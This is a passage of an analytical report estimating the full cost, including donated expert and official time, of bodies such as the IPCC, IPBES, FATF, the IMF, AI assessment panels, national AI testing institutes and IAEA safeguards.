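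NASA ended its contract for the unit in February 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) first reported this days before an IPCC session in China, which the unit's staff could no longer attend. Katherine Calvin, the American co-chair of Working Group III, was also NASA's chief scientist at the time. The administration later fired her from NASA, but she remained co-chair, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. If her NASA salary had covered some of her work as co-chair, as seems likely, the IPCC lost that in-kind support as well.

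Reports of the money at stake give similar amounts but describe them differently. Paul Voosen's article for *Science*, *NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025), reports that the Biden administration had committed roughly $1.5 million to the unit. The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld describes about $1.5 million as a pledge to the IPCC that Congress had not yet appropriated. The two may well refer to the same money, but only the *Science* article links it to the unit. Neither report gives the period covered, so the amount should not be counted as an annual cost. For comparison, nine people at IPBES's P-4 rate would cost $1.6 million a year.

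The co-chairs then rebuilt the unit gradually. A head of science started work in Germany in May 2025, and in August the co-chairs established two operations posts in Luxembourg. A senior scientist joined the Kuala Lumpur office in October. In March 2026, thirteen months after the contract ended, the co-chairs were still hiring for the Luxembourg posts, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). Staff at a Singapore university, where Working Group II has part of its own unit, were helping with the authors' web portal.

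By then the United States had announced that it would leave the IPCC altogether. Governments met without the United States in Bangkok that month and faced a budget shortfall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

The CHF 904,508 in the revised 2025 budget was for the Kuala Lumpur office, which already existed when NASA ended the contract, and did not fund a replacement for the American staff. Donor countries, including the United States, had agreed to fund that office jointly, and the sum includes American contributions from 2023 and 2024. The amount was CHF 620,575 in the IPCC's August draft (IPCC, 2025) and rose to its final level in October.

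The headline budget therefore rose while the unit's resources fell. Losing the Washington staff did not reduce the budget, because it had never included their cost. The Malaysian budget line added CHF 904,508 in the same year. An analyst who saw only the budget would have concluded that support for Working Group III had grown.

The IPCC's list of donors is no more useful. In October 2025 the budget paper still named the United States among the governments supporting technical support units, eight months after the contract ended. The earlier money for Malaysia may justify the entry, but the list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell a government that pays for most of a unit's staff from one whose past gift is still being spent.

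American cash contributions are easier to follow because they appear in the accounts. The United States gave the trust fund CHF 1,445,000 in 2024, 27 per cent of the contributions recorded that year, and nothing in the first half of 2025.

### Why the UN sent its borrowed officers home

The United Nations once borrowed staff on a much larger scale. As peacekeeping grew in the early 1990s, governments lent its peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers and kept paying them. The UN called such staff "gratis personnel".

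Developing countries objected that only rich states could afford to keep officers in New York at their own expense. The department that planned missions, many of them in poorer countries, therefore drew much of its military staff from a small group of wealthy governments. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government and calls for recruiting them from as wide a geographical range as possible. Relying on officers whose pay and next promotion depend on a defence ministry at home is hard to reconcile with either principle.

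Supporters of the loans replied that the UN needed people with recent military experience and could not recruit them quickly enough. Lent officers could indeed arrive before member states had agreed to pay for new posts, which matters when a mission is starting.

In September 1997 the General Assembly largely sided with the critics. Resolution 51/243 asked the Secretary-General to phase out gratis personnel, and the last of the peacekeeping officers had left by early 1999. The UN could still borrow people, but only for very specialised work that its own staff could not do, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate until the Assembly had decided on funding. The ban also did not cover young professionals whom governments sponsor under separate schemes.

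The UN created paid posts to take over much of the work. At IPBES's 2019–20 cost for a P-4 officer, replacing a hundred people would cost about $18 million a year. The actual bill would have been lower, because salaries were lower in the 1990s and the UN did not have to replace every officer. All member states shared the cost through their peacekeeping contributions. Rich countries pay most of those contributions, so they still funded much of the work but could no longer choose who did it.

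A change of this kind lowers the ratio of full cost to headline cost, as the WMO proposal would have done at the IPCC. A body may have a low ratio simply because it has a rule against free staff.

The objection to gratis personnel also applies to the Working Group III unit. One government supplied nine of its ten staff, which gave that government a privileged place in the group's daily work and left the other members exposed when it withdrew. Posts funded by all members would have spread that risk, but they would have required a larger trust fund when the IPCC was already spending more than it received.

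## Unpaid expert time

UNEP knows what it pays the officer it lends to IPBES. A university is less likely to know what it gives when one of its ecologists writes an IPBES chapter, because it pays the same salary with or without the chapter. Estimates of donated expert time therefore start from a count of people:

*D = P × s × c*

Here *P* is the number of people who take part in a year, *s* is the share of a working year each person gives, and *c* is the annual cost of one full-time person. Multiplying *P* by *s* gives the labour in person-years, without putting a price on it.

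IPBES counted 533 experts in 2019 and 498 in 2020, a total of 1,031 if anyone active in both years is counted twice. It assumed that each expert gave 10 to 20 per cent of their time each year, or 103 to 206 person-years in total. Valued at $52,000 per person-year, that time comes to $5.4 million to $10.7 million, the range in the IPBES ledger.

IPBES used the same method for its total for 2014 to 2020. Its headcounts for those years add up to 5,586, which gives a range of $29.0 million to $58.1 million. The published range of $29.4 million to $57.7 million differs by about 1 per cent.

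IPBES's *Dispositifs financiers et budgétaires pour la Plateforme* (2023) extends the estimate to 2022. By then the donated time was worth $36.2 million to $72.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.4 times the $52.1 million in cash the fund had received. The ratio was the same up to 2020 because the headcount and the cash grew at about the same pace. This is not evidence that the estimate is right, because IPBES assumed the same time share and salary each time.

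### What an expert costs

The $52,000 average comes from *Paying the Professoriate*, a 2012 book that compares academic pay in 28 countries. IPBES considers those countries representative of its members' geographical diversity, but if the average gives every country equal weight, a country that supplies forty authors counts no more than one that supplies a single author. Governments also tend to nominate established researchers, who earn more than the average academic. For both reasons, the figure is probably too low for the experts who do the work.

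The $52,000 salary figure is also old. In its 2023 paper, IPBES still used it to estimate that 775 experts gave time worth $4.0 million to $8.0 million in 2022. If academic pay had risen by 2.5 per cent a year since 2012, the salary would have been about $66,600 by 2022, and the estimate would have been $5.2 million to $10.3 million.

However, IPBES took salaries at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. In a country where prices are half the American level, a university salary of $20,000 at market exchange rates counts as $40,000. IPBES's cash is in ordinary dollars, so adding the two overstates what employers in cheaper countries spend. The adjustment still has some merit, since an hour of a Kenyan ecologist's time is worth no less to a chapter than an hour of a Swiss ecologist's.

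The largest omission is what employers pay on top of salary. The multiplier of 1.4 derived from the FSB's accounts raises the $52,000 salary to a full employment cost of $72,800. The table shows how the 2019–20 estimate changes at this cost and at two higher ones. Its ratios use the $8.2 million IPBES spent and the $3.4 million of listed in-kind support.

| Annual cost per person | Basis | Donated time, 2019–20, US$ million | Full-to-headline ratio |
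|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | IPBES's academic salary | 5.4–10.7 | 2.1–2.7 |
| $72,800 | The same salary with pension, insurance and other staff costs | 7.5–15.0 | 2.3–3.2 |
| $150,000 | Assumed full cost of a senior researcher in a well-paid country | 15.5–30.9 | 3.3–5.2 |
| $180,600 | IPBES's price for a P-4 officer, as a guide to replacement cost | 18.6–37.2 | 3.7–6.0 |

The second row is the best of these measures of what employers gave, because it corrects a clear omission without assuming that every author works in a rich country.

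The first three rows include no share of the university's buildings or library, although authors depend on both. The IPCC offers its authors free access to journals through UNEP, but only 3 per cent of respondents to a survey of its physical science authors had used it, and most of those who commented said their own institutions gave them enough access. Journal subscriptions are excluded under the rule for work that would happen regardless, because a university would subscribe anyway.

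### How much of the year they give

IPBES applies a range of 10 to 20 per cent of a working year to everyone it counts, which is 22 to 44 days in a 220-day year.

The workloads are unlikely to be so similar. Members of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the scientific work, may have to go through hundreds of applications when IPBES selects experts, and they read drafts of each assessment at several stages. In its guidance for governments nominating members, IPBES (2025) warns of "a significant time commitment".

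The load also changes from year to year. The external *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) found that running several assessments at once puts particular stress on every part of IPBES, and recommended spreading out the expert panel's tasks. An estimate based on a fixed share per expert misses such peaks because it changes only with the headcount, so an expert who joins a second assessment may add nothing to it.

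Depending on the time share and salary assumed, the estimates in the table range from $5.4 million to $37.2 million, a sevenfold difference. All of them are based on the same 1,031 expert-years.

### An estimate for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC publishes no equivalent of IPBES's calculation in its budget paper, but a letter it sent to governments in August 2025 contains most of the information needed to make one (IPCC, 2025). The IPCC had by then chosen the 664 experts from more than 3,771 nominees. They are coordinating lead authors, who each help to run a chapter; lead authors, who write its sections; and review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with comments. The workload for both groups of authors is "several months of work in addition to attending meetings", according to the letter.

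Half a year of work per author is a reasonable central assumption. The IPCC's budget plans include four lead author meetings per working group. Each meeting lasted a week in the previous assessment, so attending all four takes about a month. That leaves five months for reading, writing and answering reviewers. Spread over three years, half a year is 17 per cent of a person's time, which falls within IPBES's range. This is only mildly reassuring, because IPBES's range is itself an assumption.

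Half a year each from 664 people is 332 person-years. The table gives the cost of this workload and three others, at IPBES's salary and at $150,000. The lowest workload, 300 hours per person, is one reading of the "hundreds of hours" that Inside Climate News attributes to IPCC authors, and its cost is based on a working year of 1,700 hours.

| Work per person, including meetings | Person-years | At $52,000, US$ million | At $150,000, US$ million |
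|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 117 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| 3 months | 166 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| 6 months | 332 | 17.3 | 49.8 |
| 9 months | 498 | 25.9 | 74.7 |

The central estimate may be a little high because it treats review editors as authors. Review editors made up about 15 per cent of the physical science team last time. If the same share of the 664 experts gave only a month each, the total would fall by 13 per cent, to about 289 person-years.

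The IPCC budget paper gives a planned budget of CHF 44.7 million for 2025 to 2028. If the 2026 draft is replaced with the budget the Panel approved, the total falls to CHF 43.5 million, or $48 million to $54 million at 0.9 to 0.8 francs to the dollar. On the central assumption, the authors' time is worth about a third of this total at IPBES's salary and about as much as the total at a salary of $150,000.

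However, budgets overstate cash spending. The IPCC spent about two thirds of its 2025 budget, and governments have agreed only a partial budget for 2027. If spending stayed at two thirds of these plans, it would total CHF 29 million, and the authors' time would be worth 0.5 to 1.5 times that amount. Adding roughly CHF 18 million for technical support units and the two lent secretariat posts over four years would bring the full cost to between two and three times the headline cost of CHF 29 million.

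This is close to the IPBES result, but the two estimates share too many assumptions to confirm each other. The IPCC ratio is probably also too low, because the trust fund's spending covers meetings for a special report on cities and two reports on greenhouse gas accounting, whose authors are not among the 664.

### Who does the work

Some IPCC authors do far more than others. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) draws on more than 200 interviews and on visits to twelve lead author meetings during the Sixth Assessment. One coordinating lead author said that some people in the chapter "did zero work", while many outside contributors did more than the lead authors. Other interviewees described colleagues who lost interest or never really started.

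*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints. The survey went to the 234 authors and review editors who worked on the physical science report, and received 152 responses. Respondents described a commitment of several years with periods of extreme workload, and some reported that lead authors had stopped engaging partway through. That left more work for everyone else, especially the coordinating lead authors.

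Connors and her co-authors point out that the people who stopped contributing probably did not answer the survey. Response rates ranged from 90 per cent among coordinating lead authors to 42 per cent among review editors, so the answers over-represent the people with the most work. Multiplying a typical respondent's workload by 234 would therefore overstate the total.

Drop-out affects the total less than these accounts might suggest. If a tenth of the 664 authors and editors left halfway through and nobody replaced them, the loss would be about 17 person-years, or 5 per cent. If their colleagues did the missing work, the total would not change. An estimate based on the headcount is badly wrong only when the work moves to people who were not counted.

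The physical science report had 615 contributing authors, who supply text or figures on particular topics but do not attend the lead author meetings in that role. Of these, 135 were already official authors of the same report and 41 were authors from the other two working groups. That leaves about 439 people outside the official teams, nearly twice the number of the report's 234 official authors.

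If contributing authors are as common in all three parts of the Seventh Assessment, it will have about 1,250 of them. Assuming each works for two weeks, they would add 57 person-years.

Chapter scientists are usually early-career researchers who compile drafts, manage references and keep track of review comments. One coordinating lead author said in the survey that the chapter team could not have managed without its two chapter scientists, and asked for funding for such posts in future. Working group reports in the last assessment had 12 to 18 chapters each. One half-time chapter scientist for each of 45 chapters would add about 68 person-years over three years. If a university or government pays someone specifically for this job, the cost belongs under listed in-kind support instead.

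Reviewers' time is the hardest to estimate. The first draft of the IPCC's report on cities drew over 30,000 comments. At 10 to 30 minutes per comment, writing them took 3 to 9 person-years, not counting the time spent reading the draft. If each of the 4,500 registered experts gave it one day, the total would be about 20 person-years, though some who registered may never have opened it. The three main reports each go through two rounds of outside review. Six rounds on the scale of the cities review would take between 18 and 123 person-years.

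Together, these three groups would raise the estimate from 332 person-years to between about 475 and 580, an increase of 43 to 75 per cent. The cost would range from about $25 million, using IPBES's salary figure, to $87 million, using $150,000 per person-year. Every step after the headcounts depends on an assumption about time, so the range is more useful for showing roughly how large the omission is than as a budget figure.

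Each author's workload may also be growing. The survey team found that between the physical science reports of 2007 and 2021, the number of climate papers in the most cited journals rose by more than 500 per cent and the number of review comments by more than 260 per cent. Author teams grew far more slowly, and they shrank between the last two assessments. Authors must answer every comment in writing, which many respondents called a heavy burden, partly because they had to work in basic Excel files and merge them afterwards. One suggested using machine learning to group similar comments. The Seventh Assessment has 8 per cent fewer authors and editors than the 723 experts of the Sixth, so an estimate that assumes a constant half-year per person would show donated effort falling when it may well be rising.

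Time logs would improve these estimates more than refining the salary figure would. If a few dozen authors, chosen at random so that less active ones were included, recorded their hours for a year, their records could replace the assumption about hours on which all these totals depend.

### Whether evening work has a cost

O'Reilly and colleagues found that some IPCC authors, especially in the United States and Europe, get time off from teaching or committee work while they write. Others write their chapters on top of a full job because their institutions cannot afford to give them time off.

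A university that releases a professor from a course has to find someone else to teach it or drop it. If it gives no release, the university spends nothing extra, and the professor gives up sleep, family time or research to do the writing.

The simplest way to value unpaid hours is at the author's wage. A paragraph takes as long to write on a weekend as on a weekday, and a body that hired someone to write it would have to pay for the time. On this view, the formula needs no adjustment for when the work is done.

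The opportunity cost of unpaid time is harder to estimate. For people who can freely choose their hours at a fixed wage, an extra hour of leisure should be worth about an hour's take-home pay, because otherwise they would work more or less than they do. Most academics cannot earn more by working an extra hour for their university, so their free time may be worth more or less to them than their wage. It may be worth much more to a parent of small children, and much less to someone who would have spent it reading the same papers for pleasure.

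Authors also benefit from the work. Interviewees said they enjoyed it, met other experts and published with them afterwards, and one was pleased that the university president now knew who they were. An author who values these benefits highly may gain more than they give up. Like a lender's benefits from a secondment, however, these benefits do not reduce the amount of work a chapter takes.

The choice of method can change the total considerably. If authors did half of the 332 person-years in paid time and half in their own, pricing all of it at the full employment cost of $72,800 per person-year would give $24.2 million. Counting only the half paid by employers would give $12.1 million. Adding the unpaid half at $26,000 per person-year, which is half of IPBES's salary figure, would bring the total to $16.4 million, about a third below the first figure.

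People planning a new body should use the first figure or a higher one, since experts in another field may not be willing to work in the evenings. The lower figures are more useful to a government that wants to know what the IPCC costs employers today.

Some authors also spend their own money, which the formula leaves out. The IPCC expects governments to pay for their own authors' travel where they can. In an August 2025 letter, it warned that the trust fund might support only a limited number of authors from poorer countries. O'Reilly and colleagues report that authors from the least developed countries sometimes have to decide whether to spend their savings on taking part. One African author kept buying mobile data to follow an online meeting during the pandemic. Patrick Gonzalez, then a science adviser to the US National Park Service, paid for his own travel after the first Trump administration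 refused to. These sums are probably small compared with the value of the authors' time, but the people who pay them are the least able to recover them.

### Two scientific assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years.

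A single IPBES assessment is a better comparison for them than IPBES as a whole, because they concentrate on one main report at a time. IPBES's assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food and health took 165 experts three years and cost more than $1.5 million, according to Down To Earth's *IPBES plenary*. If the experts gave 10 to 20 per cent of their time, they contributed 50 to 99 person-years, worth $2.6 million to $5.1 million at IPBES's salary. Cash and donated time together come to 2.7 to 4.4 times the cash alone. This is higher than the ratio for IPBES as a whole, perhaps because the $1.5 million leaves out much of the secretariat's cost.

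The next table applies the same share of time to the AI assessments, on the assumption that nobody receives a fee. The headcount should exclude anyone whom a government, a university or the UN pays specifically to write or edit, since that cost belongs with cash or in-kind support. The higher price of $500,000 is an assumption about what a company might pay for a leading AI researcher.

| Assessment | People | Person-years per year | At $150,000, US$ million | At $500,000, US$ million |
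|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | 100 | 10–20 | 1.5–3.0 | 5.0–10.0 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 4–8 | 0.6–1.2 | 2.0–4.0 |

How an expert's time is priced matters more in this field than in ecology or climate science, where few authors could earn several times their salary in industry. An academic who turns down consulting work to write for the UN gives up more than the university pays for the same hours. Replacement cost could be even higher, because the panel would have to outbid companies for the same people.

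Calculating the ratio of full to headline cost from these figures would also require the cost of each secretariat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a national agency, provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, so an analyst would have to separate that cost from the rest of the agency's budget. The UN panel relies on the UN Secretariat, which raises a similar problem.

Labour is easier to compare than money. If each of the UN panel's 40 members gave half a year over a three-year term, as the IPCC estimate assumes for its authors, they would supply 20 person-years, or 6 per cent of the 332 in the IPCC estimate. A panel of that size could review selected topics or oversee drafts by others, but an assessment as broad as the IPCC's would need several hundred more contributors or a much larger paid staff.

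## Assessments carried out by national authorities

A FATF mutual evaluation is easier to cost than an IPCC author's work because it follows an official timetable, with a set team size, a typical length of visit and a number of weeks for each draft. The procedures (FATF, 2022) cover a six-year round of evaluations that began in 2024. FATF last amended the procedures in June 2026, but the details below come from the October 2024 text.

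### One evaluation from start to finish

The country and the FATF secretariat agree on a broad timeline at least 18 months before the plenary, the meeting of members that adopts the report. The country names a contact point, sets up a way to coordinate its agencies and pays for the training of its own officials. About eight months before the visit, the secretariat starts gathering material from earlier reports and forms the assessment team.

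A team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. Most come from FATF members. The FATF procedures oblige every member to provide assessors, so their home agencies presumably pay their salaries. The assessors also have their regular work to do, and MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that runs the same kind of evaluation for many European countries outside FATF, tells its members to manage that workload so that assessors have enough time for the evaluation.

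Seven months before the visit, the country submits a questionnaire on changes to its laws and institutions, along with an account of the risks it faces. The assessors analyse the answers, and the secretariat drafts a technical annex from their analysis. Three months later the country sends evidence on eleven "Immediate Outcomes", FATF's tests of whether a system works in practice. For this it needs statistics and case studies from police, prosecutors, supervisors and others. Three reviewers from outside the team, usually two from FATF and one from another assessment body, comment on the scope of the evaluation and on the annex.

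The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days on average. The assessors and secretariat staff spend nine or ten of those days meeting officials and private firms, and two or three more on the draft report and preliminary ratings. The country provides a secure office and, if necessary, interpreters. Under MONEYVAL's rules, the assessed country pays for interpretation.

At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary. The team has five weeks to write a first draft, the country has four weeks to respond, and the team has four more to revise. The country and the reviewers comment on the second draft, and the country meets the team for a day and a half to settle disagreements. Delegations receive the report six weeks before the plenary, which typically debates it for three to four hours. The plenary decides the final wording, and the team makes the changes.

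### A ledger in person-days

The timetable shows how long each task may take, but not how much of each week people spend on it. Assessors have about 13 weeks of desk work before the visit and 14 weeks after it, counting overlapping weeks once. The table assumes that they spend 20 to 50 per cent of their time on the assessment in those weeks. It also includes three secretariat staff for the 70 weeks from the formation of the team to publication. MONEYVAL considers three the best number for most of its evaluations.

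| Who does the work | Main assumptions | Low, person-days | High, person-days | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 3 people, 30–60% of their time for 70 weeks | 315 | 630 | FATF, apart from staff on loan |
| Assessors | 5–6 people; desk work at 20–50%; a visit of 13–16 days; 5–10 days of travel and other meetings | 225 | 564 | Home agencies |
| Reviewers | 3 people, 5–15 days each | 15 | 45 | Their employers |
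| Other governments | 20–40 reply to questions about cooperation with the country, at half a day to a day each | 10 | 40 | Those governments |
| Assessed country | Explained below | 1,240 | 4,450 | The country |
| Total | | 1,805 | 5,729 | |

At 220 working days a year, the total is 8 to 26 person-years for one evaluation.

The assessed country does about 70 to 80 per cent of the work, and the estimate for its share is the least certain. It assumes that a central team of two to six officials works full-time for 75 weeks, or 750 to 2,250 person-days. Another 300 to 1,800 come from 15 to 30 agencies that each spend 20 to 60 days on evidence and replies. Meetings during the visit add 90 to 200, assuming four meetings a day that each take half a day from five to ten officials. Two days of training for 50 to 100 officials add 100 to 200. A small country could need far less, and a federal state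 with many regulators could need more.

As a rough check, the secretariat row implies 9 to 17 full-time staff at six evaluations a year, or 17 to 34 per cent of the 51 policy staff FATF had in 2023–24. That share is plausible for a secretariat that also writes standards, trains officials and follows up on past evaluations.

The ledger excludes delegations' time, following the boundary used for IPBES. Apart from the assessed country and Russia, whose membership FATF suspended in 2023, 38 members can read and debate each report. If each spent one to three person-days on a report, they would add 38 to 114 person-days. The ledger also excludes the time of the banks and other firms that assessors interview, as well as fares, hotels and interpreters' fees.

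Training the assessors adds a little time. By mid-2024, six FATF-led courses for the new round had qualified 209 people, 126 of them from FATF. If each course takes five working days, those 126 people spent 630 person-days in training, or about 17 for each evaluation in the round.

### A year of evaluations

FATF has 37 active member jurisdictions to evaluate, excluding Russia and the two regional organisations that are also members. That is about six evaluations a year over six years. The version of the procedures that FATF (2022) released before the round began allowed for two or three reports at each plenary, or six to nine a year with about three plenaries annually.

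The next table converts six evaluations into a ratio of full cost to headline budget. It omits the secretariat's days because FATF's budget already pays for most of them. One column prices a person-year at $100,000, an assumed full employment cost for a national official, and the other uses IPBES's $180,600 for a P-4 officer. FATF's headline budget for 2025 is EUR 15.4 million, or about $17 million at an assumed $1.10 to the euro.

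| National work counted | Person-years per year | Ratio at $100,000 | Ratio at $180,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, reviewers and other governments | 7–18 | 1.04–1.10 | 1.07–1.19 |
| The same, plus the assessed countries | 41–139 | 1.24–1.82 | 1.43–2.48 |

Foreign assessors are the best-known free resource in the FATF system, but their time adds little to its full cost. The IAEA's regular budget is nearly 29 times FATF's budget. Adding the highest estimate for the work of assessors, reviewers and other governments to FATF's budget would reduce that multiple only to about 24. FATF's full cost is much larger than its budget only if it includes the time of officials who prepare their own country's evaluation.

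The figures in both rows are somewhat low because they exclude work after the plenary, when members also supply experts to check whether countries have fixed the problems that an evaluation found. A separate group reviews the countries with the most serious weaknesses, and its lead reviewers must commit to at least four plenary cycles, or more than a year. In 2023–24, FATF published follow-up reports on eight members.

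FATF's budget also covers only part of the worldwide system that uses its standards. Nine regional bodies, including MONEYVAL, evaluate most of the other jurisdictions. They adopted more than 20 evaluations in 2023–24, three of them jointly with FATF, according to FATF's annual report. The Council of Europe funds MONEYVAL's activities from its ordinary budget. Dividing FATF's EUR 15.4 million by the roughly 200 jurisdictions committed to its standards gives EUR 77,000 each, which excludes the cost of the regional secretariats and the national work.

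The South Korean government and the city of Busan fully fund FATF's training institute in Busan. Their money may already be included in FATF's budget, 34 per cent of which comes from voluntary contributions for specific projects. If so, listing the institute as in-kind support would count it twice.

### Preparation and compliance

A finance ministry may publish a budget figure for "FATF" work, but the figure may include the cost of complying with FATF's standards as well as the cost of preparing for an evaluation. An estimator can separate the two by asking which spending would continue if FATF cancelled the evaluation but kept its standards. Spending on the central team, the interpreters and the translation of laws for the assessors would stop, so it counts as preparation. Spending on bank supervision, company ownership registers and financial crime investigations would continue, so it counts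 as compliance. A national risk assessment is also compliance, even though the assessors rely on it, because the standards require one anyway.

The cost of an evaluation is easy to confuse with the cost of reforms because of when evaluations take place. Assessors give credit only for laws in force by the end of their visit, so a government has good reason to pass reforms in the year or two before the visit. It may then mention the coming evaluation in a budget line that mainly pays for new regulators and computer systems.

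Australia's federal budget for 2024–25 set aside A$166.4 million over four years (about $108 million at an assumed 65 US cents to the Australian dollar) to reform the country's rules against money laundering. The ledger's highest estimate for an assessed country is 4,450 person-days, worth $3.7 million at IPBES's rate. The reform money is about 30 times as much, and it excludes what banks, lawyers and estate agents spend to follow the new rules. Adding it to FATF's costs would make the total reflect the state of Australian law more than the work of an evaluation.

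Budget lines can also understate costs. MONEYVAL allows countries to hire outside consultants, though the consultants may not attend meetings with the assessors or see the team's drafts. Consultants' fees are easy to find in the accounts, but a preparation budget that listed only new spending would omit the hours of a prosecutor who spends a month compiling case studies, because the ordinary payroll covers them.

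Which costs to count depends on the comparison. FATF's ratio of full to headline cost includes governments' preparation for evaluations but not compliance. A comparison with an inspectorate should include preparation only if it also includes what inspected states spend on receiving inspectors and keeping records for them. A planner who wants to know how many people a new agency must hire can leave preparation out, since governments would have to prepare whether the assessors were borrowed or employed. Governments would still want to know that each evaluation might take 6 to 20 person-years of their officials' time.

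### The same job on the IMF's payroll

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also carry out these assessments, using their own staff. FATF expects them to lead five or six assessments of its members in each round, about one a year. They must use a similar timetable, and the FATF plenary must approve the result. FATF also expects them to follow the same or similar procedures, as set out in its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*.

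When the IMF leads an assessment, the IMF rather than national authorities pays for the assessors' time. The table values all staff time at CHF 250,000 per person per year, which is roughly what the FSB's secondees cost, some of whom come from the IMF.

| Work on one assessment | Person-days | Cost at CHF 250,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Support and coordination | 315–630 | CHF 360,000–720,000 |
| Assessors | 225–564 | CHF 260,000–640,000 |
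| Both | 540–1,194 | CHF 610,000–1.36 million |

FATF's budget would include only the first row for an evaluation that FATF led. The IMF's budget would include both rows, so the same assessment would look 1.7 to 1.9 times as expensive at the IMF. Neither budget would include the assessed country's work.

This comparison tests the accounting but not the number of days, which comes from the FATF ledger. Actual IMF staff time could be lower, since people who assess countries for a living need less training and may write faster. The best check would be a staff-time figure from one of the IMF's periodic reviews of its work against money laundering. A figure from before 2024 would need adjusting because it would probably overstate the desk work. In the current round, assessors re-examine mainly the legal requirements where the country's laws or FATF's standards have changed, and the secretariat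 carries over the rest from earlier reports.

FATF will eventually need to set a price for an assessor, because members that have not supplied their minimum number of people by June 2031 face a charge "commensurate with the value of human resources not provided". MONEYVAL expects each member to provide experts for at least three evaluations in the round. In exceptional cases a member may pay instead, and a standard formula sets the amount at the replacement cost, which covers recruiting, training and using someone else. If published, this formula would be more useful to planners than a salary scale.

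Such payments would raise a body's headline budget without increasing the number of evaluations. If every FATF member paid and the secretariat hired its own assessors and reviewers, six evaluations a year would require 15 to 35 full-time staff, including the staff who already support evaluations. This range also covers the time that other governments now spend answering questions about the assessed country.

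### Joint tests by national AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test AI systems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members. Its joint tests resemble FATF evaluations in that national staff do the work on their own employers' time. But the institutes examine AI models instead of countries, and in the early exercises they aimed to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was fit for release.

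Before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. A larger exercise in 2025 covered two models in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and both people and AI models graded the answers. Another exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

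The language exercise has enough countable parts for a rough ledger. The number of teams and all the times below are assumptions.

| Task | Assumptions | Low, person-days | High, person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and check prompts | 6,000 prompts, 5–10 minutes each | 63 | 125 |
| Grade answers | 12,000 answers, 2–5 minutes each | 50 | 125 |
| Plan, run and write up the tests | 9 teams, 20–60 days each | 180 | 540 |
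| Total | | 293 | 790 |

The total is 1.3 to 3.6 person-years, or $0.2 million to $0.5 million at an assumed $150,000 per person-year. Computing would add little to this for short text answers. Agent tests could cost considerably more per task, because an agent may take many steps and whoever checks its work has to read a long record of them.

Not all of this staff time is attributable to the network. An institute that wanted to test models in its own language would have written some of the prompts and run some of the tests anyway. If half the time each team spent planning, running and writing up the tests would have been spent anyway, the time attributable to the network would fall to between 203 and 520 person-days. The remainder would include agreeing on a common method and comparing results, which an institute working alone would not need to do.

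The institutes' total budgets are far larger. Canada's 2024 federal budget allocated C$50 million over five years to its institute. The UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for a new institute. These commitments were made in different years and cover different periods, so adding them up would not give an annual total for the institutes, let alone for the network.

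The Canadian institute's funding averages C$10 million a year. If nine teams had shared the language exercise equally, each would have spent 33 to 88 person-days on it. At an assumed C$200,000 per person-year, that is C$30,000 to C$80,000, or 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of the institute's average annual funding. Counting the whole budget as a cost of the exercise would overstate Canada's contribution more than a hundredfold. Even if the institute took part in several exercises a year and attended regular meetings, most of its budget would go to domestic research, advice to ministers and tests it chose itself.

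The full cost arguably includes a little more than the hours worked. The teams could take part only because their governments had already paid for laboratories, computing and specialist staff. A new international body without such members would have to build that capacity itself, at a much higher cost than the ledger shows. Similarly, FATF can borrow a financial investigator for a few months because a national police force has spent years training one.

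The full-to-headline ratio is of little use for the network. Members pay for joint tests from their own budgets, and if the network itself has almost no budget, dividing the full cost by it gives an enormous number that does not measure the amount of work. Person-days per exercise are a better measure. For tests of models that companies have not released openly, the count should also include the developer's staff who arrange access and answer questions, since they play a similar role to officials in a country under FATF evaluation.

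## What inspectorate budgets leave out

When IAEA inspectors visit a nuclear power station, the operator's staff escort them, produce records and open stores, and the operator pays for that time. The agency's budget therefore leaves out work done by those being inspected, as FATF's does. But the total budget is still far too high a figure for the cost of inspection, because most of it pays for other things.

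### How much of the IAEA's budget pays for inspection

The IAEA calls its checks on nuclear material *safeguards*. Its 2026 budget document allocates €171.4 million for operations and €1.0 million for capital investment to nuclear verification, which is almost entirely safeguards. Together these make €172.4 million, or 39 per cent of the €442.1 million regular budget. The figure is easy to find because the agency separates it out each year to calculate what each member owes, as in its paper on contributions for 2026.

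Most of the remaining operational money goes to nuclear power and science (€47.7 million), nuclear techniques for health, food and the environment (€48.5 million), safety and security (€42.8 million) and central administration (€94.6 million). Another €31.1 million pays for managing aid projects in member states, and a separate fund pays for the projects themselves.

| Figure for 2026 | € million | Multiple of the safeguards budget |
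|---|---|---|
| All IAEA resources, including money it hopes to raise | 758.9 | 4.4 |
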